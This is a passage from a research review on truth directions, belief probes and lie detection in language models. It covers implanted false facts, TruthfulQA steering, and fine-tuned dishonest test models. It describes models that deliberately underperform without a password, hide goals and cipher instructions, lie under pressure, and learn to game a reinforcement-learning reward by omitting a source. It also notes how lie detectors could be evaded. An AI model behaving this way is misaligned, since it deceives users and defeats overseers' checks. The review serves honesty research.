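J ≈ ∂h_final / ∂h_l

which describes how a small change in the activation h_l would change the activation in the last layer. Multiplying h_l by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a list of words that the activation favours. The researchers counted how often these included "false", "wrong", "mistaken" and similar words in English and Chinese.

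In the original model, a false fact in the tag made such words much more common. After training on many facts, the model used them about as rarely for a false tagged fact as for a true one. A model trained on documents about a single fact showed few signs of doubt about that fact but still showed doubt about others.

The original model rarely asserted the false facts, so for the comparison Sutradhar and Roger had it read text written by the trained model. Some of the original model's doubt could be a reaction to that text, although readings taken from the prompt alone gave similar results. Training also reduced the words of doubt for false statements outside the tag, so part of the change is not specific to the fact the model was supposed to accept.

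For prompted models, this readout seems to conflict with the truth probe. Llama's probe scored prompted falsehoods as true, while the original Qwen's activations favoured words of doubt. However, Llama was given the best of 20 persuasive texts, and Qwen only a bare statement in a tag. Applying both readouts to the same prompted model would show whether a high truth score can occur alongside doubt elsewhere in the activations.

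Sutradhar and Roger also warn about using a measure of belief as a training reward. Their model sometimes wrote "the provided facts state that…", a sign that it was following the prompt instead of stating its own view. They used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact and never mentioned its source, even in the reasoning. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched that of models trained on documents about one fact. But the reward was nearly the same as the belief rate, so the model could earn it by learning not to mention the tag. On questions that assumed the true fact, the extra training slightly lowered the belief rate.

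A truth probe would have the same weakness if developers trained a model to score well on it. The reward here did not depend on words of doubt, so their absence is somewhat better evidence than the belief rate, though the training could have affected them indirectly.

### Four criteria for a belief

These tests disagree partly because they measure different things we expect of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a model can meet each one to a different degree. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these criteria to language models in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, using linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer).

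| Criterion | Requirement | Result in Mendozza and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the readings match the facts where the model should know them | strong in large models |
| Coherence | the readings follow logic and do not depend on phrasing | moderate |
| Uniformity | one way of reading the representation works for every subject | consistent directions after training on diverse data |
| Use | the model relies on the representation to choose its output | steering reliably changes behaviour |

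Beliefs can be false, but a probe for them still has to be accurate on questions where we can assume the model is right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the problem to understanding someone who speaks an unknown language. We would begin with whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and assume the speaker is mostly right about these. We could discover that the speaker is wrong about monetary policy only after learning the word for "yes". In the same way, Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on facts the model knew, then applied it to an implanted falsehood. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a probe that tracks a property such as "true and easy to check online" could be just as accurate on settled questions as one that tracks belief.

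Researchers can test whether a representation is coherent without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. It should also give consistent probabilities to combinations of sentences, and the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". But what most Westerners believe may be just as coherent as what the model believes, so coherence alone may not show which of the two a representation encodes.

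Uniformity matters partly because it lets us read a model's beliefs on new subjects. A model that stored truth along a different direction for each subject might still have beliefs, but we could not read them on a subject we hadn't studied. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips between subjects as non-uniform, even if it lies along the same line. Evidence on transfer between domains is mixed, so the consistency that Mendozza and Søgaard found probably depends on how varied the training data are.

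Under the criterion of use, changing the representation should change the model's behaviour as a change of belief would. If a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, moving its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" might make it recommend a newspaper instead. The right change depends on the model's goal, though, because a liar needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest speaker does.

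Mendozza and Søgaard think their results support the view that language models can have beliefs, at least on some standard philosophical accounts. The results make it harder to dismiss truth directions as artefacts of probing. But a representation of educated opinion could also satisfy all four criteria on subjects where the model agrees with educated people. Implanted false facts are useful because they make the model disagree with educated people. The gravity model shows that an implanted fact can pass a test of use but fail a test of coherence.

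### Believing a fact or playing a believer

Training on synthetic documents teaches a model to predict text from a world in which the implanted fact is true. The model may have learned to write as someone from that world would, without changing its own belief. If so, a high truth score for the implanted fact is evidence that the truth direction encodes what the speaker would believe rather than what the model believes.

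Asking the model to stop pretending does not show whether it believes a false fact, because a model that keeps pretending will insist that cakes bake at 450°F just as one that believes it would. Sutradhar and Roger accept this limit. When a model acts on a false fact about its own situation, they do not claim that it believes the fact, since it may only be going along with the prompt. Their original model sometimes went along openly. In one test, 30% of its responses acted on a false fact in the tag, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. Reinforcement learning made such citations rarer in the trained model.

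The features for hypothetical scenarios in the adversarial probe fit the acting account, because a model might store an implanted fact as true within a scenario. The small effect of persona fine-tuning on truth scores counts against this account, because it suggests that learning to speak as a character is not normally enough to invert a probe. The comparison is imperfect because the persona training data did not cover the claims that the researchers later scored, while the synthetic documents covered little else.

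A better test would have the model play a character whose belief differs from its own, like the first section's pastry chef, who knows that 450°F is wrong. If the probe still scored 450°F high while the chef recommended 350°F, it would be tracking something other than the chef's belief. The test should also include a conversation in which the chef argues for 350°F, since such conversations moved Gemma's scores much further than a description of a character moved Llama's.

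On some accounts of belief, a model that always acted as if it believed a claim would count as believing it. Minimal functionalism, one of the views that Mendozza and Søgaard discuss, holds roughly that a belief is any state that does what beliefs do. If a model used 450°F in every calculation, plan and argument, there might be no further question of whether it really believed that figure. The difference between acting and believing still matters for lie detection if the model would go back to 350°F in some situation.

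### Statements on which a model has no belief

The belief reading also has to allow for claims that a model neither accepts nor rejects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three cases by how strongly the model's knowledge K supports a statement φ and its negation:

- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds

Most probes learn from labels that record what people know rather than what the model believes. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labelled "false" because Bissau is not in Congo, but a model that had never encountered the name would have no belief about the statement.

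Besides the invented places mentioned earlier, they made up medicines, diseases and words that should be unknown to any model. Their own probe combines three linear classifiers, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and can return more than one label when the evidence is unclear. Across 16 models, it classified the three kinds of statement much better than two-way probes that could abstain, and it transferred better to new subjects.

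The result suggests that "neither" is not just the midpoint between true and false. Suppose true statements lay at 1 on a line, false ones at −1 and unknown ones at 0. The best directions for detecting "true" and "false" would then be exact opposites, and no linear classifier could pick out the unknown statements, because they would lie between the true and false ones. The directions Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found were far from opposite. Their effective rank was 1.93, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean two directions at right angles.

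The third classifier may detect unfamiliar names instead of missing beliefs, though, because invented names are themselves unusual. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added familiar fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." These lay further from ordinary factual statements in the activations than the statements with invented names did.

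They then tested how much each kind of statement disturbs the classification of real truths. In one experiment, they retrained the probe with either the invented or the fictional statements labelled as true. In the other, they put 100 of these statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The table shows how many of the real truths accepted at first were no longer accepted afterwards.

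| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.3% | 0.4% | 59% | 43% |
| Medicines | 5.8% | 0.8% | 66% | 60% |
| Word meanings | 47% | 5.9% | 53% | 45% |

(These percentages follow from the published counts. Dies and colleagues divide by all true statements instead, so their largest figures are 32.7% for the probe and 36.3% for the prompt.)

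The probe experiment changes only the probe's labels, not the model, although Dies and colleagues describe the resulting changes as retractions of belief. The 47% therefore shows that invented definitions and real ones have similar activations. This may be because many of the real words are obscure, such as "hoagy" for an Italian sandwich, and the models have little information about them either. For cities, labelling random activations as true had almost the same effect as labelling invented statements as true (2.0% against 2.3%), so that result provides little evidence about unfamiliar content.

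The prompt experiment changes the model's answers, but after reading 100 statements about places that don't exist, the model may choose "neither" out of caution while still believing that Surat is in India.

Implanting a fact can make a model worse at distinguishing known things from unknown ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including an invented mineral called orrenite. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model trained on many tagged facts kept most of it. A truth probe might then give an implanted fact a high score partly because the model has become more likely to accept unfamiliar claims in general. To check for this, researchers could also score invented claims that appear in none of the training documents.

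## Common misconceptions: separating truth from what people usually say

Researchers can use popular errors, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, to test whether a truth direction encodes common opinion, without changing the model. But if the model has learned that the claim is false, its belief matches the truth, so the test can't show which of those two the direction encodes.

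### A test built from popular errors

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to measure how often language models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, and each question comes with several true and false reference answers. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong. They tested the first batch on GPT-3, discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They did not filter the other 380 this way.

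TruthfulQA uses a literal standard of truth, so an answer that repeats a superstition counts as false even if the question invites it. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 produced an answer about mirrors reflecting light, while the largest produced the superstition about seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues call answers like this imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text. GPT-3 also said that 1241 × 123 is 14812 (it is 152,643), but it did not learn that error from its training text. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more superstitions. Consistent with the second prediction, Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models did better when one to three words in each question were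 changed to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions did not explain the result. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size.

TruthfulQA is an imperfect test of the opinion reading because Lin and colleagues did not measure how common each error is, and some of the "popular" errors may be rare in the training text. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers 94% of the time.

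### What "No comment" does to a score

Lin and colleagues also judged whether answers were informative, because "No comment" counts as truthful. The best model in the original study gave true answers to 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% for the human participant.

Later studies often multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. This product is meant to penalise evasion but can reward it. LLaMA-7B, for example, gives 31.6% true and 96.7% informative answers, for a product of 30.6%. Suppose it replaced a fifth of its answers, all of them false, with "No comment". It would then be 51.6% true and 76.7% informative, and the product would rise to 39.6%, even though no more of its answers would be both true and informative. Further replacements would keep raising the product until the two percentages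 were equal.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA both to find truth directions and to measure the effect of steering along them. They combined the questions with their reference answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs. For each attention head in LLaMA-7B, they recorded the head's output at the last token of the answer and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads were no better than guessing. The best, in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate on pairs outside its training data. (Calling every answer false would be right about 56% of the time.)

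They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48 of them. In each layer, attention changes the activation x to

x′ = x + Σ Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h)

Here a_h is the output of head h, and the matrix Q_h converts it into a change in the full activation. The vector θ_h is the truth direction for that head, or zero if the head was not selected. The standard deviation of the head's output along that direction is σ_h, so α sets the size of the shift in standard deviations. For example, if σ_h is 0.2, α = 15 adds 3 along that direction. The model repeats the shift for every token it writes.

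The difference of class means worked best for steering, as it had in the experiments on city statements. It raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 45.1%, while the probe's own weights raised it to 36.3%, contrast-consistent search to 34.7% and random directions to 32.3%.

The next table compares the method with alternatives. The LLaMA-7B results are based on using 5% of the questions for training or as examples, and the others on using half. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups trained to follow instructions. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the truthful answer a higher probability than any other answer.

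| Model and method | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| with fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| with steering | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| with example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| with examples and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| with steering | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
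| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| with steering | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

Stronger steering made the models less helpful. As the steering strength α increased, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, and the product of truth and informativeness rose at first and then fell. Dividing that product by the percentage of true answers gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna.

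*Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported larger gains from training probes on answers cut off at random points. Of the 48 best attention heads for unfinished answers, only about 40% were also among the best for finished ones. The heads most useful for judging a complete answer may therefore not be the best ones to change while the model is still generating it. In Llama-2-7B, the method raised the share of true answers from 40.8% to 74.5%, but lowered the share of informative ones from about 92% to 75%.

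### Truth, caution or the benchmark's standard

Steering adds the same vector for every question, so Li and colleagues could store it in the model's parameters. That vector cannot contain the facts about mirrors or knuckles, so a better answer must come either from information the model already had or from a change in how it answers.

Some of the published answers look like better use of information the model already had. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, LLaMA-7B without steering answered that global warming is not happening. With steering, it answered that cold weather tells us nothing about global warming.

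Many of the other improvements are less impressive. In five categories, covering advertising, conspiracies and easily confused names, 23 of 84 answers changed from false to true and six changed from true to false. In five of the 23 improved answers, the model declined to comment or said the answer was not known, and in two it stopped after a single word. In the category about people, eight answers improved, but none gave the right person's full name. One question describes a chess-playing software entrepreneur called Elon and asks for his surname, which is Gasper. The model originally answered "Elon Musk", and with steering it gave a short biography of Musk, which counted as true, presumably because it was mostly accurate.

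A model can also score higher on TruthfulQA by denying things more often. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of the benchmark's questions assume something false, so "no" is often the right answer. The steered LLaMA-7B no longer said that Salieri killed Mozart, instead claiming that the two men were not contemporaries. That claim is false, but the language model that graded the answers accepted it as true.

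But refusals cannot explain most of the gain in LLaMA-7B. In the run that produced these answers, the share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, while the share of informative answers fell only from 96.7% to 93.3%. Steering also made the model less cautious on some questions, such as which razor is best, where it had declined to name one but now recommended Gillette. In *Truth Forest*, however, refusals and other uninformative answers could account for up to half of the gain in Llama-2-7B.

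The multiple-choice results are better evidence that steering mainly changes how the model answers. When Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions, the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were true rose by 17.5 percentage points, but its multiple-choice score rose by only 0.2. With half the questions, the score rose by about three points. The score is a coarse measure, because the truthful answer can become more probable without overtaking the false ones, but including examples in the prompt raised it by almost seven points.

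Those examples also raised the share of true answers slightly more than steering did. They may have worked by showing the model which standard of truth the test applies. Someone who asks what happens if you smash a mirror might want to hear about the superstition, so a model that mentions bad luck may not have confused folklore with fact. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt told the model to take questions literally.

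The directions' transfer to other benchmarks is some evidence that they affect truthfulness. Li and colleagues applied the same directions to ordinary factual questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model could not gain by refusing to answer, because it was scored on whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Without steering | With steering |
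|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

These gains are modest, but caution doesn't easily explain them. The most likely explanation for all the results is that the shift helps the model use the information it has learned somewhat better, but has a much larger effect on the manner of its answers.

### A direction trained on misconceptions

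Directions from TruthfulQA may differ from those trained on simple facts. Suppose the model knows the right answers, so that truth and belief agree, and let u_T be the vector for both. Let u_O be the vector for common opinion. A true statement about a city is also a popular one, so training on cities gives a direction of u_T + u_O. In TruthfulQA, the true answer is often the unpopular one. If this were always so, the difference of means would be

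w = u_T − u_O

This direction would give an ordinary true statement a score higher than a false one by

(u_T − u_O)·(u_T + u_O) = |u_T|² − |u_O|²

As with negated statements, the probe fails if the two vectors are equally long and reverses its labels if u_O is longer. This might partly explain why the probe that Liu and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on other datasets, although narrow training data could have the same effect.

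Steering along this direction would push a model away from popular claims, including correct ones. LLaMA-7B showed little sign of this. It still answered that humans landed on the moon, and its scores on ordinary factual questions rose slightly. Either it has only a weak opinion vector in these heads, or the true answers in TruthfulQA are not unpopular enough to reveal it.

### Learning truth from groups of authors

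Joshi and colleagues propose the persona hypothesis to explain why a model trained only to predict human text would have a truth direction. Some authors are more reliable than others. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control is more reliable about vaccines than the conspiracy website InfoWars. Authors who are reliable on different subjects may also have something in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could then group them into a "truthful persona", infer from a text whether its author belongs to this group, and predict the next words accordingly. This persona exists only as a pattern in the training text, unlike a character named in a prompt.

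Before Alpaca answered a TruthfulQA question, a linear probe on its activations at the end of the question predicted with up to about 70% accuracy whether the answer would be truthful. The model may have inferred what kind of person would ask such a question. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might also have detected a false assumption in the question's wording.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. Human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%, even though learning that blood type does not affect personality, for example, does not help answer a question about the climate. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-answering data produced no such gain. The effect may be partly specific to the benchmark. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of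 error. Fine-tuning on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering truthful answers to 31%.

The most direct test of the hypothesis used small models trained on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation started with a label for its author. In the first version, two authors usually used the true meaning of every operator and two usually used the false one. In the second, every author was reliable about some operators and unreliable about others. Probes trained on half the operators were better at predicting truthful answers on the other half in the first version than in the second.

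Joshi and colleagues then added an author who was reliable about three operators and had written nothing about a fourth. If the data contained a group of generally reliable authors, the model generalised from the first three operators and predicted the true meaning of the fourth. Otherwise, it predicted the false meaning, apparently by copying the most similar author. However, these authors were easier to identify than real ones because the text named them.

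### Learning truth from neighbouring sentences

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on named authors or differences in style. It assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat, so a model can better predict the second claim if it represents the first as false.

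The paper's artificial training data consist of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are the correct ones. Otherwise, both are random. A model that can tell from the first pair which case it is in can predict the second attribute better. With many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a sequence is true provides 1 bit of information when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even so, a one-layer model trained on 99% true data learned to separate true sequences from false ones. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and the linear separation appeared suddenly after about 7,500.

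Llama 3 8B behaves as this account predicts in one respect. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, lowered the probability of the correct completion by a factor of about 4.6. Adding a truth direction raised that probability again.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place counts as "false". The clustering may therefore reflect negation more than unreliable authors.

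### When most texts are wrong

The two accounts make different predictions about popular errors. Suppose the training data include 100 texts about cracking knuckles.

| Authors | Say it causes arthritis | Say it does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Others | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| All | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The artificial model compares a text with the attribute that appeared most often in its training data, which here is "arthritis". Its truth direction would therefore give the misconception a high score. This is the simplest version of the opinion reading, in which the direction tracks what people usually say.

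A model that tracks groups of authors would reach the opposite result. Reliable authors wrote only 5 of the 70 texts that assert the link (7%), but 20 of the 30 that deny it (67%). Denying the link is therefore evidence of a reliable author, so a direction that encodes the truthful persona would score the denial higher. The model could learn which authors are reliable from subjects on which most people are right.

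If reliable authors shared the error, both accounts would predict a high score for it. Neither account would help if the training data never contained the correct claim. Joshi and colleagues say that, on their hypothesis, a model could not generalise to contexts in which it had seen no true statements. The persona hypothesis therefore predicts something closer to the opinion of reliable authors, which is right more often than common opinion but can still be wrong, so it supports neither a strict truth reading nor a simple opinion reading. It also overlaps with the speaker reading, because the direction would encode what kind of author is writing.

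The accounts differ partly because false attributes in the artificial data are random, so no particular error is common. If false pages repeated the same errors, a model could learn that the arthritis claim usually appears alongside other false claims. Clustering of falsehoods would then lead to the same prediction as the persona hypothesis. A model that stores only the most frequent attribute could not learn this pattern, but a larger one might.

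Neither group tested the case in the table. In the arithmetic experiments with a truthful persona, reliable and unreliable authors wrote about the same number of equations, so the true answers were not in the minority. Repeating the experiment with fewer equations from the reliable authors would test whether a probe still tracks their answers. The work on city statements controlled for likely text, but that control doesn't settle this question.

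### What sounds true, at different stages of training

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models judge claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound plausible. They used checkpoints (versions saved during training) from two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. The prompt first gave labelled examples in which truth and plausibility agree, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The model then had to judge a claim for which truth and plausibility disagree.

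| Type of claim | Number of claims | Examples in the prompt | Claim to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising truth | 287 | 8 | "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper" |
| Common misconception | 277 | 100 | "Frogs are reptiles" |

The rules "say whether the statement is true" and "say whether the statement sounds true" fit the labels in the prompt equally well. The same ambiguity arises when a truth probe is trained on simple facts, but here it affects which rule the model follows.

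Wen and colleagues found that models switched back and forth between the two rules during training, often suddenly, instead of steadily improving. They found similar switches on other tasks. In one, where the answers in the prompt happened to count upwards, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on standard tests stayed stable over the same training, so the switches don't just reflect a general loss of ability.

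In this experiment, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. They did not look for a truth direction, so a checkpoint that calls frogs reptiles might still represent the claim as false in its middle layers, as the quirky models did with Bob's wrong answers, or its truth direction might change along with its answers. Sounding true is also not quite the same as being commonly said. Many people have heard that frogs are reptiles, but few have an opinion about the conductivity of silver.

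None of the experiments described so far trains a probe on simple facts at each checkpoint and then tests it on surprising truths and common misconceptions. To make the results interpretable, researchers would need to limit the test to claims that the model gets right when the prompt clearly asks for literal truth. If the probe scored these claims correctly even at checkpoints where the model answered with what sounded plausible, that would count against the opinion reading. If the probe's scores changed with the model's answers, the direction would be a poor guide to what the model knows.

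Researchers could also use OLMo 3 and Apertus to test the two accounts of where truth directions come from, because both models' training data are public. For each misconception, they could count how many texts repeat it and how many correct it, and check how reliable the sources are on other subjects. The probe should fail mainly on errors that most texts repeat if the direction reflects frequency, and mainly on errors that reliable sources repeat too if the direction reflects a truthful persona.

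## Dishonest test models: steering, fine-tuning and lie-detector rewards compared

Steering improved LLaMA-7B's answers on TruthfulQA, but a model that repeats a superstition may be mistaken rather than lying. To study honesty, researchers need models that assert things they believe are false. In the Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared ways to make such models honest and ways to detect their lies. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone.

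### Five dishonest models

Two of the five test settings use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. The other three use models fine-tuned to lie or to hide what they know.

| Setting | What the model misreports | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | answers to multiple-choice questions, when the user seems likely to misuse them | it answers correctly when the question is neutral |
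| MASK | facts that its assigned role gives it a reason to deny | it answers correctly without the role |
| Password Lock | solutions to maths problems, when a password is missing | it solves them when the password is there |
| Secret Side Constraint | an instruction in a simple cipher, which it obeys but denies knowing about | it obeys new instructions in the same cipher |
| Auditing game | its goal of pleasing the models that score its answers in training | it reveals the goal in response to some unusual prompts |

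The second setting comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy. The paper reports that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In one of its prompts, the model works for Joe Biden's re-election campaign and a voter asks whether Biden kept a promise about student debt.

For Harm Pressure and Password Lock, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to the neutral version of each question (for Password Lock, the version with the password) and kept the question only if at least 75% were correct. A model counted as honest on a question if its accuracy under pressure was less than 20 percentage points below the original model's neutral accuracy. In the other three settings, a second Claude model judged the responses using background information that the lying model also had.

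The researchers did not let any technique use labels or examples from the test settings. This matches the situation where honesty is most useful, when nobody can check the answer. It also provides evidence about the model's beliefs, because training on unrelated data can't supply the solutions to maths problems. If a model solves more of them after such training, it must already have been able to find the solutions.

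Password Lock is the least convincing case. The model learned to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was absent, so it may not realise that its wrong answers are wrong. When the researchers had it write the user's next message in such conversations, it rejected 77% of wrong solutions, but also 40% of correct ones. The auditing game is also uncertain, because nobody knows how well the model understands its own goals.

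The Harm Pressure labels have held up better. Cooney checked them with another model, which flagged one as incorrect and 15 as possibly ambiguous. In a similar public dataset of answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model gave a different verdict on 34% of the supposed lies.

### Fine-tuning, prompts and steering

Without any intervention, the models were honest on 27% of questions, averaged over the five settings. The best fine-tuning raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%.

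To make the training data, Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception. In one, the model must act as a car technician who understates serious faults. In half of the training examples, a user asks whether the model has deceptive goals and it admits that it does. In the other half, the model has already given misleading advice, and it confesses when the user asks whether the advice was honest. None of the data covers maths problems or secret ciphers.

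Fine-tuning of any kind might undo a model's training to lie. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the models on code, ordinary instructions and web text, all of which improved honesty much less. The most likely explanation is that practice in admitting deception made the models answer honestly more often in other situations too. But some of the training data resembles the tests, with questions about deceptive goals like those in the auditing game and system prompts like those in MASK.

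The combined method reached about 80% or more in Harm Pressure, MASK and Secret Side Constraint. In Password Lock, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. The auditing game was hardest, with 36% honesty from fine-tuning and 10% from prompting. But an auditor who can verify a confession needs only one, and four attempts with a prompt were about as likely to produce at least one honest answer as a single attempt with the fine-tuned model.

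Wang and colleagues also tried to train a separate "honest-only" character into the model, hoping that it would share the assistant's knowledge but not its tendency to lie. This worked no better than ordinary honesty fine-tuning. The character still lied sometimes, and training it to be honest also made the assistant more honest.

Steering helped less. Working at a middle layer, the researchers took the steering direction from a single pair of texts, one where a model with a harmful system prompt confesses to its goals and one where it denies them. Adding random noise to the activations generally did not help, except in Password Lock.

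Fine-tuning used thousands of examples and steering used one pair, so the methods were not equally developed. Wang and colleagues warn that the weaker techniques might improve with more work.

### A stronger test of steering

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives steering a fairer test. The researchers collected Llama 3.3 70B's responses to 50 scenarios, once with an honest system prompt and once with a malicious one. They averaged the activations over each response, fitted a logistic regression and tried every layer, finding that layer 26 of 80 worked best. In a post on the same work, *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, they report that this steering cut the model's dishonesty on MASK by about 60%, compared with the roughly 15% they attribute to the steering used by Wang and colleagues.

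They compared adding the same vector to every token with two methods that change only tokens on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One moves each such token to a fixed position on the honest side. The other moves each token across the boundary by an amount proportional to the token's distance from the boundary. They also had a judge compare each steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's answers. A 50% win rate would mean no loss of quality.

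| Method | Honest on MASK | Ordinary answers preferred to the unsteered model's |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | – |
| Same vector for every token | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Dishonest tokens moved to a fixed position | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Dishonest tokens moved in proportion to distance | 75.5% | about 42% |

The method that improved honesty most also made ordinary answers much worse. Many tokens in harmless answers lay near the boundary or on its dishonest side, and this method moved them a long way unnecessarily. The proportional method barely changed tokens near the boundary.

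This also suggests that the direction detects more than lies. It came from the contrast between honest and malicious system prompts, so it may partly encode whether the model is following a malicious instruction. It would still be useful for steering. In *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must deceive the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%.

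The direction also still worked after fine-tuning. Training on risky financial advice lowered Llama's honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering with the original model's direction raised it to 79.4%. Steering also reduced the share of misaligned responses to other questions from 40.7%, but 24.2% were still misaligned, so such training evidently changes more than honesty.

These results weaken the claim that fine-tuning is better than steering for honesty, but they do not reverse it, because no one has compared the improved steering with honesty fine-tuning on the same model. The results are also much stronger than those Ying and colleagues got with a general truth direction. However, the two directions came from different contrasts, and a direction for being honest may differ from a direction for what is true.

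### Asking the model or probing it

The simplest lie detector Wang and colleagues tested was the lying model itself. They quoted a conversation to it and asked whether the assistant had made any factually inaccurate statements. The average AUROC was 0.82, rising to 0.88 when they first made the model more honest with fine-tuning and a prompt. Using a steered model as the classifier gave only 0.54.

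Asking the models worked partly because they had learned to lie in particular situations but not to defend those lies everywhere. A model that defended its lies everywhere could defeat this method, and the researchers did not try hard to build one.

Probes did worse, though Wang and colleagues tested them less thoroughly. They trained linear probes on Claude Haiku 3.5 with pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on lies told in role play. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.70, or 0.82 when they read only the last token. An earlier Apollo Research study with a similar setup on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96. The probes transferred poorly to the auditing game, and the researchers then dropped them, so there is no five-setting average to compare with the 0.82 average from asking.

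Their definition of a lie also puts probes at a disadvantage. It includes cases where a model generally knows that a claim is false but is confused when it makes the claim. The activations at that moment may contain no sign of the falsehood, whereas a later question makes the model consider whether the claim is true. Cooney uses a narrower definition, under which the model must know, in the context where it lies, that the claim is false.

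Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 for "correct multiple-choice answer". A detector based on this feature was perfectly accurate on that model's version of the Harm Pressure setting. The model therefore represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, as the quirky models did in Bob's contexts. But the detector works only for multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could pick out the feature only because they knew what the setting involved.

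Cooney tested probes on models with better evidence of what they believed. He fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to write down a hidden belief in their reasoning, then deny it in their answers. Some believed that the user was female and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but said they didn't know the user's gender. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, barely better than guessing. The accuracy of a probe trained on the model's reply to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

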